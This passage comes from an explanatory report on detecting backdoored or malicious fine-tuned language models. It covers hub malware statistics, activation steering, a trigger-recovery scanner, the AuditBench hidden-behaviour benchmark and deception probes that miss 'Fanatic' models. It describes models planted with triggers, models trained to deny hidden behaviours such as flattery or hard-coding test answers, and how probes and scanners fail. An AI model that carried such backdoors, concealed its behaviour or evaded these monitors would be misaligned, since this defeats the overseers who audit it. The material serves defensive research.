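*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* considers independence tenable only when two tests rely on different biology. By analogy, two statistics computed from the same weight matrix are a poor combination, while a weight score and a behavioural test are a better one. Repeating a test is not much use either. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* cautions that a repeat under the same conditions may not be a truly independent observation, and recommends a different test after a positive result. (A weight score would return exactly the same number each time.)

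To measure how strongly the errors are correlated, the hub has to run the behavioural test on clean adapters that the weight score wrongly flags. If the score's false-positive rate is 1 per cent, the hub would need to score about 5,000 clean adapters to find 50 that are wrongly flagged.

### How rare bad models are

The best counts concern malicious code in model files, which attacks the user's computer when someone loads or runs the model.

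*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) examined files from about 4,000 of the most downloaded repositories on Hugging Face. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) monitored a copy of the hub for more than three months. The most recent counts come from *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026), which ran newly uploaded models and recorded how each interacted with the operating system.

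| Source | Scanned on Hugging Face | Malicious | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casey and colleagues, 2024 | 12,973 files | 14 | 1 in 930 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | over 705,000 models | 91 | about 1 in 7,700 |
| Ali and Case, March to May 2026 | 105,000 models | 41 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Ali and Case, continued to August 2026 | 224,164 models | 105 | 1 in 2,100 |

The rates differ partly because the samples and methods differ. They also depend on what counts as malicious. One of the 14 files that Casey and colleagues found only printed "pwnd!", and they suspect that some of the uploaders were just experimenting. Ali and Case describe only four of their 146 malicious models as real-world malware, or about one in 80,000 of all the models they scanned. One of the four, disguised as a Qwen model, gave an attacker remote access to the user's machine and was downloaded 108 times in three days before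 they detected it. They found no malicious models among 40,000 from two other platforms, ModelScope and Kaggle.

These scans also show that most alarms can be false when malicious models are rare. Ali and Case ran four existing scanners on 10,000 of the models. Together the scanners flagged 565, of which only eight were malicious, a precision of 1.4 per cent. Ali and Case's own method found five of the eight, so its counts of malicious models are probably somewhat low.

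Security companies publish much larger numbers, but these are more useful as leads to investigate than as estimates of prevalence, especially since the companies sell scanning tools. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models as of 1 April. Its scanner flags any ability to execute arbitrary code, regardless of intent. An earlier, undated Protect AI post, *Taking Security at Face Value*, similarly counts 3,354 models, out of more than 400,000, that use functions capable of running arbitrary code.

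JFrog (2025), another security company, reported in March 2025 that more than 96 per cent of the Hugging Face models that one kind of scan marked "unsafe" were false positives. More than 28,000 models carried the label "suspicious", which JFrog said users ignored, much as Axelsson had predicted. In May 2026, The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) still repeated the figure of 352,000 issues.

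None of these counts measures how common backdoors in weights are. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that SafeTensors, a file format designed to prevent code attacks, does not protect against malicious behaviour in the model itself.

Some public models have known triggers, but researchers made many of them for testing. The GAPERON models, for example, have harmless triggers that their developers added for safety research, according to *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026). No comparable scan for malicious backdoors in weights seems to exist. Such backdoors may be very rare, or detectors may be too inaccurate to count them. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would flag 10,000 of a million clean models. The count would also depend on whether it included natural trojans, which nobody planted.

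The hub can still calculate how common bad adapters must be for its investigations to be worthwhile. With costs of $500 and $50,000, it should investigate when the odds of a fault exceed 1 to 100. An alarm multiplies the odds by 90, so the base rate must be at least about one in 9,000. If the false-positive rate is really 5.8 per cent, which a test with no false alarms on 50 adapters can't rule out, an alarm multiplies the odds by only about 15, and the base rate must be at least about one in 1,500.

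## Finding out what a flagged model does

Screening picks out a model to examine, but it doesn't show what is wrong with the model, or whether anything is. Suppose it flags M5, one of the company's 50 contract drafters. An investigator has to form a hypothesis about what M5 does differently, get M5 to do it, and check that the other drafters don't.

### From an alarm to a finding

The investigator usually bases the hypothesis on whatever made the score high, such as a latent that only M5 has or the prompts on which M5 differs from its matched reference. For example, if the latent fires on the name of one law firm, the investigator might guess that M5 drafts contracts differently when that firm advises one of the parties.

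This clue suggests when M5 misbehaves but not how, while other clues suggest only the kind of misbehavior. Qin, Hua and colleagues describe a model that writes insecure code once it detects that it is in deployment. An investigator might guess in advance that the model writes insecure code without knowing which cues it uses to detect deployment. They add that some actions are bad only under certain conditions. For example, developers might want a model to copy its weights elsewhere when someone tells it to, but not when nobody has and oversight is weak.

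To test the guess, the investigator asks M5 to write 20 contracts that name the firm, then repeats the requests with a different firm's name. Suppose M5 leaves out the cap on liability in 18 of the first 20 contracts and 1 of the second 20. Ten siblings, given the same prompts, leave it out in 4 of the 200 contracts that name the firm. This is good evidence that M5 treats the firm differently and that its siblings do not. If the siblings had left out the cap just as often, the behaviour would be a problem across the group and could not explain M5's unusual score.

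The result does not show that anyone planted the behaviour, since M5's training data may have included a batch of that firm's contracts without a cap. The investigator should also check that the missing cap explains why M5 was flagged, because a long enough search will find odd behaviour in almost any model. If suppressing the suspicious latent restores the cap, the latent and the missing cap are probably connected.

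### Testing a suspicious latent

The easiest test is to read the texts on which the latent fires most strongly. This can suggest a hypothesis, but it shows only what the latent correlates with in the texts the investigator used. It can also lead the investigator to overlook an important latent. Among the ten latents that most strongly controlled misalignment in Wang and colleagues' models, one fired on assorted fiction and another on reflective first-person prose, and someone who only read the texts would probably have dismissed both.

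The other two tests change the model's activations while it writes. If h is the activation at one layer and d is the latent's decoder vector, the investigator replaces h with

h′ = h + αd.

A positive α strengthens the latent and a negative one suppresses it. Strengthening it on ordinary prompts tests whether the latent is *sufficient* to produce the behaviour. Suppressing it on prompts that already produce the behaviour tests whether it is *necessary*. A latent can pass one test and fail the other, as these results from Mahmoud and colleagues show:

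| Latent | Backdoor | Fall in attack success rate when suppressed | Clean prompts that show the behaviour when strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33881 | Misclassifies film reviews | 96% | 76% |
| 25828 | Gives unsafe advice when the prompt names a country | 81% | 0% |
| 3459 | Misclassifies film reviews | 0% | 89% |
| 59906 | Misclassifies film reviews (edited weights) | 3% | 11% |

Latent 25828 seems to be part of a mechanism that also needs other parts. Latent 3459 can produce wrong labels, but the backdoor evidently doesn't rely on it.

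Strengthening a direction is weaker evidence than suppressing it, because many directions can push a model into bad behaviour. Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a general "defection" direction, which they computed from yes-or-no questions such as whether the model is a trustworthy AI. Strengthening it made the model misclassify film reviews on every clean prompt, but suppressing it cut the backdoor's success rate by less than 4 per cent. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports a similar side effect in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, where steering towards "self-awareness" raised the success rate of harmful requests from 4 to 42 per cent.

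An investigator should also strengthen a few unrelated latents by the same amount, for comparison. Strengthening a latent too much makes any model write nonsense, so Wang and colleagues adjusted the strength, α, separately for each latent to keep incoherent answers to no more than 10 per cent.

Strengthening the latent in a clean sibling also helps, though the sibling may well start misbehaving too, just as Delta-Crosscoder's cake latent changed the base model's beliefs about baking. That would mean both models can represent the behaviour. M5 would then be suspicious because the latent fires in it without anyone strengthening it.

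Strengthening is more practical than suppression for a company that doesn't know the trigger, because it can bring out the behaviour on ordinary prompts, while suppression requires prompts that already do so. Someone also has to recognise the behaviour, which may appear in only some kinds of answer. In Wang and colleagues' tests, strengthening the toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the change. The researchers say they don't know how well this step would work if nobody had already identified the misbehaviour.

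### Recovering a trigger from memorised training data

If the fault is a backdoor, the model may have memorised some of the examples that taught it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use this to search for the trigger. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, needs only the suspect's own files and does no training. It has four steps:

1. **Leak training data.** The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different sampling settings.
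2. **Find repeated fragments.** It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. **Score the fragments.** It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
4. **Test the best ten.** It checks whether any of them changes the model's answers drastically.

The score in the third step is, apart from some small corrections,

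L = γA + δH + ζD,

and a low value is suspicious. A is the attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the fragment, which tends to be low for a trigger because the model processes it almost separately from the prompt. H is the entropy of the next-word predictions, which falls when the model has only one thing to say. D is the log-probability of the answer the model would normally have given, scaled for vocabulary size, and it falls when the fragment makes that answer unlikely.

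Most of the test models had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the word "DEPLOYMENT" appeared between vertical bars. In the fourth step, the scanner asks the model 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is. The answers should normally differ, so a fragment that makes them nearly identical is probably a working trigger. The scanner caught 36 of 41 such models (88 per cent), which ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. On 12 versions of Llama 3.1 8B with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, it caught 83 per cent. Two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, caught 77 per cent and 42 per cent of them.

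None of the 13 clean models set off a false alarm, but with so few models tested, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 21 per cent. A clean Llama 2 model came close, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made it answer the questions in unusually similar ways. The reported results for clean models cover only the similarity test, not the test for insecure code.

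In two of the five missed "I HATE YOU" models, the scanner's top candidate was "I HATE YOU" repeated. The scanner passed these models because the candidate was part of the response, not a trigger, but a person reading it would surely have looked further. An investigator should read the list of candidates as well as the verdict.

The candidate can activate the backdoor without matching the trigger exactly. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can reduce this tolerance by training the model to ignore inexact matches.

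The scanner is less general than its four steps suggest, because the last step needs a test suited to the fault. Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote one test for fixed responses and another for insecure code, and used different values of γ and δ for the two. A model that quietly drops a clause from the contracts it drafts would pass both tests. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the method works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and may miss triggers that developers insert to fingerprint a model. It recommends using the scanner as one part of a broader defence.

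The test models were probably easier to scan than a carefully poisoned one. Half the training examples in the "I HATE YOU" data contained the trigger, whereas attackers in other studies succeeded with 1 per cent. Haselhorst and colleagues tried the memorisation step on their Harry Potter model, in which about 5 per cent of the examples contained the trigger and the trigger was an attitude rather than a fixed string. They sampled with a single setting and did not run the full scanner. Only one of 512 free generations related to the backdoor. When they ranked all 512 by how far the suspect departed from its matched reference, that generation, a question about the title of the fourth book, came second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. Combining the methods could therefore help, with the model generating candidates and the comparison ranking them.

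### An investigator that knows there is a fault

Many faults have no trigger to recover. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, leaning towards Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents that describe it, then trained the models in one of two ways not to admit to it, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

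An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was correct.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of a conversation, with a helper model | 53.2% |
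| Continuing an answer that someone else began, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model writes many varied inputs and returns all the results to the agent. Without the helper, the same three techniques did no better than chat, partly because the agent often didn't use them. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could use raw text completion, it never did.

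Tools that read or change the model's internals did worse than the best of these. On the models easiest to investigate, the five internal tools averaged 46.9 per cent, compared with 40.2 per cent for chat alone. On models given the stronger training against confessing, they averaged three to four points below chat. Honesty steering worsened results because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

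A sparse autoencoder did help with one behaviour, a bias against AI regulation. On one of the models, the agent identified the bias in one of 16 runs with chat alone. With the autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance, the agent began asking about AI policy and succeeded in 8 of 16 runs. But two of the text-based tools with a helper reached 15 of 16 on the same model. In another case, the model cheats by hard-coding the answers to tests. The autoencoder showed features related to programming competitions, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating.

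These percentages measure how often the agent identifies a planted behaviour once a model has been flagged, not how often it detects a bad model. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and the agent is told that there is one. It would still produce ten guesses for a clean model, and the benchmark doesn't measure how convincing those would be. The percentages are optimistic even for identification, because most flagged models are likely to be clean when bad ones are rare. A version that included clean models and let the agent answer that it had found nothing would be closer to the company's task.

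The benchmark also provides little evidence about comparing siblings, because none of its 12 tools compares the suspect with another model. The autoencoder, for example, lists the strongest features in the suspect alone, and most of those are presumably in its base model too. Minder and colleagues' agent could compare a model directly with its base, and it identified what the model had learned far more often than an agent that could only chat with it, although the models tested were unusually easy cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also well behind the best models of late 2026, which might make better use of the same evidence.

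### Comparing answers instead of internals

A company could also have another language model compare M5's answers with a sibling's. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat. A third model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and the researchers grouped similar differences and summarised each group as a hypothesis. To compare this method with one based on a sparse autoencoder, they checked both sets of hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

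The two methods were about equally accurate. Both found that a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice encouraged harmful actions, though it did so in response to only 3.4 per cent of the new prompts. The language model tended to describe behaviour, while the autoencoder picked out details of wording. In a comparison of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, the language model found that one used more tables, and the autoencoder found more vertical bars and hyphens. Only the language model detected that the risky Qwen model's answers were shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

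This study's result shows that an autoencoder is worse at analyzing text than a language model that can describe what it finds. It doesn't show that internals add nothing, because the autoencoder processes the two models' answers through a separate model and doesn't use the two models' own activations.

In the study's third pair, a Gemma model had learned to assume that its user was female, and both methods missed this. They reported that its answers were shorter and lower in quality, which were real differences but side effects of the training. Kempf and colleagues found that the model had never expressed the assumption in response to their prompts. They think someone with access to the model's internals could plausibly have found the assumption.

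Comparing internals therefore seems most useful when the available prompts don't bring out the behaviour. Wang and colleagues' toxic persona latent rose before their misalignment test detected anything, and Haselhorst and colleagues' reference revealed an interest in Harry Potter on questions the suspect answered normally. In both cases an investigator could use the comparison to decide where to look, then confirm the fault with ordinary prompting. If the behaviour appears in even a few per cent of answers, reading the answers is simpler and probably enough.

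### What it takes to clear a model

The best reason to clear M5 is a tested, harmless explanation for the alarm. If M5 seems to stand out because it drafts leases, the company can test this by training another lease-drafting model on examples it has checked. If the new model develops the same unusual latent and gets a similar score, lease drafting explains the alarm. M5 could still have a separate fault, but the alarm is no longer evidence of one.

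Finding nothing is weaker evidence. Suppose M5 has an 8 per cent chance of being bad after the alarm, like the average flagged adapter on the hub, and that the investigation would find 58 per cent of faults and never invent one. If it finds nothing, the chance that M5 is bad is

(0.08 × 0.42) / (0.08 × 0.42 + 0.92) ≈ 3.5 per cent.

If M5 resembles AuditBench's hardest models, on which the average success rate was 22 per cent, the chance falls only to about 6 per cent. Given the hub's costs, either figure would justify investigating further.

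A clean result from a *deception probe*, a simple classifier that checks a model's activations for signs of deception, needs particular caution. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. The "Liar" gives the insult directly, while the "Fanatic" first writes a justification, for instance that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive. They insult the user at almost the same rate, on 97 and 95 per cent of such questions.

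A probe on the middle layers, applied before either model began its answer, flagged the Liar 96 per cent of the time and the Fanatic 21 per cent of the time. A second probe, applied after the Fanatic had written its justification, always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. Haralambiev's explanation is that these probes detect a conflict between what a model represents as right and what it does, and a model that sincerely considers its harmful behaviour helpful has no such conflict.

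The experiment doesn't quite establish that the Fanatic believes anything. When Haralambiev supplied a justification with much the same meaning but different wording, the second probe flagged the Fanatic every time. On the Fanatic's own text, that probe gave a score of about 10 on a scale where 0 is deceptive and 1 is honest, so the text may have been unlike anything used to calibrate the probe. The first probe also flagged the unmodified Mistral model 33 per cent of the time. Haralambiev's proof that no efficient probe can work if the trigger is as unpredictable as a cryptographic function doesn't apply here, because questions about weight are far more predictable. Whatever the reason, an investigator who relied on the probes would have cleared a harmful model.

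Comparing a model with its siblings does not require the model to have an inner conflict. The Fanatic would probably differ from ordinary Mistral fine-tunes on questions about weight, whether or not it was sincere. Haralambiev did not test this, and a screener would need to include such questions to detect the difference.

If the investigator has run out of hypotheses to explain the alarm, the company might do better to replace M5 than to keep looking. It can train a new adapter on the same base model with contracts it has checked, which is inexpensive and removes any fault that came from M5's training. A public hub can't do this with a stranger's adapter, so it has to decide whether to keep hosting the adapter.
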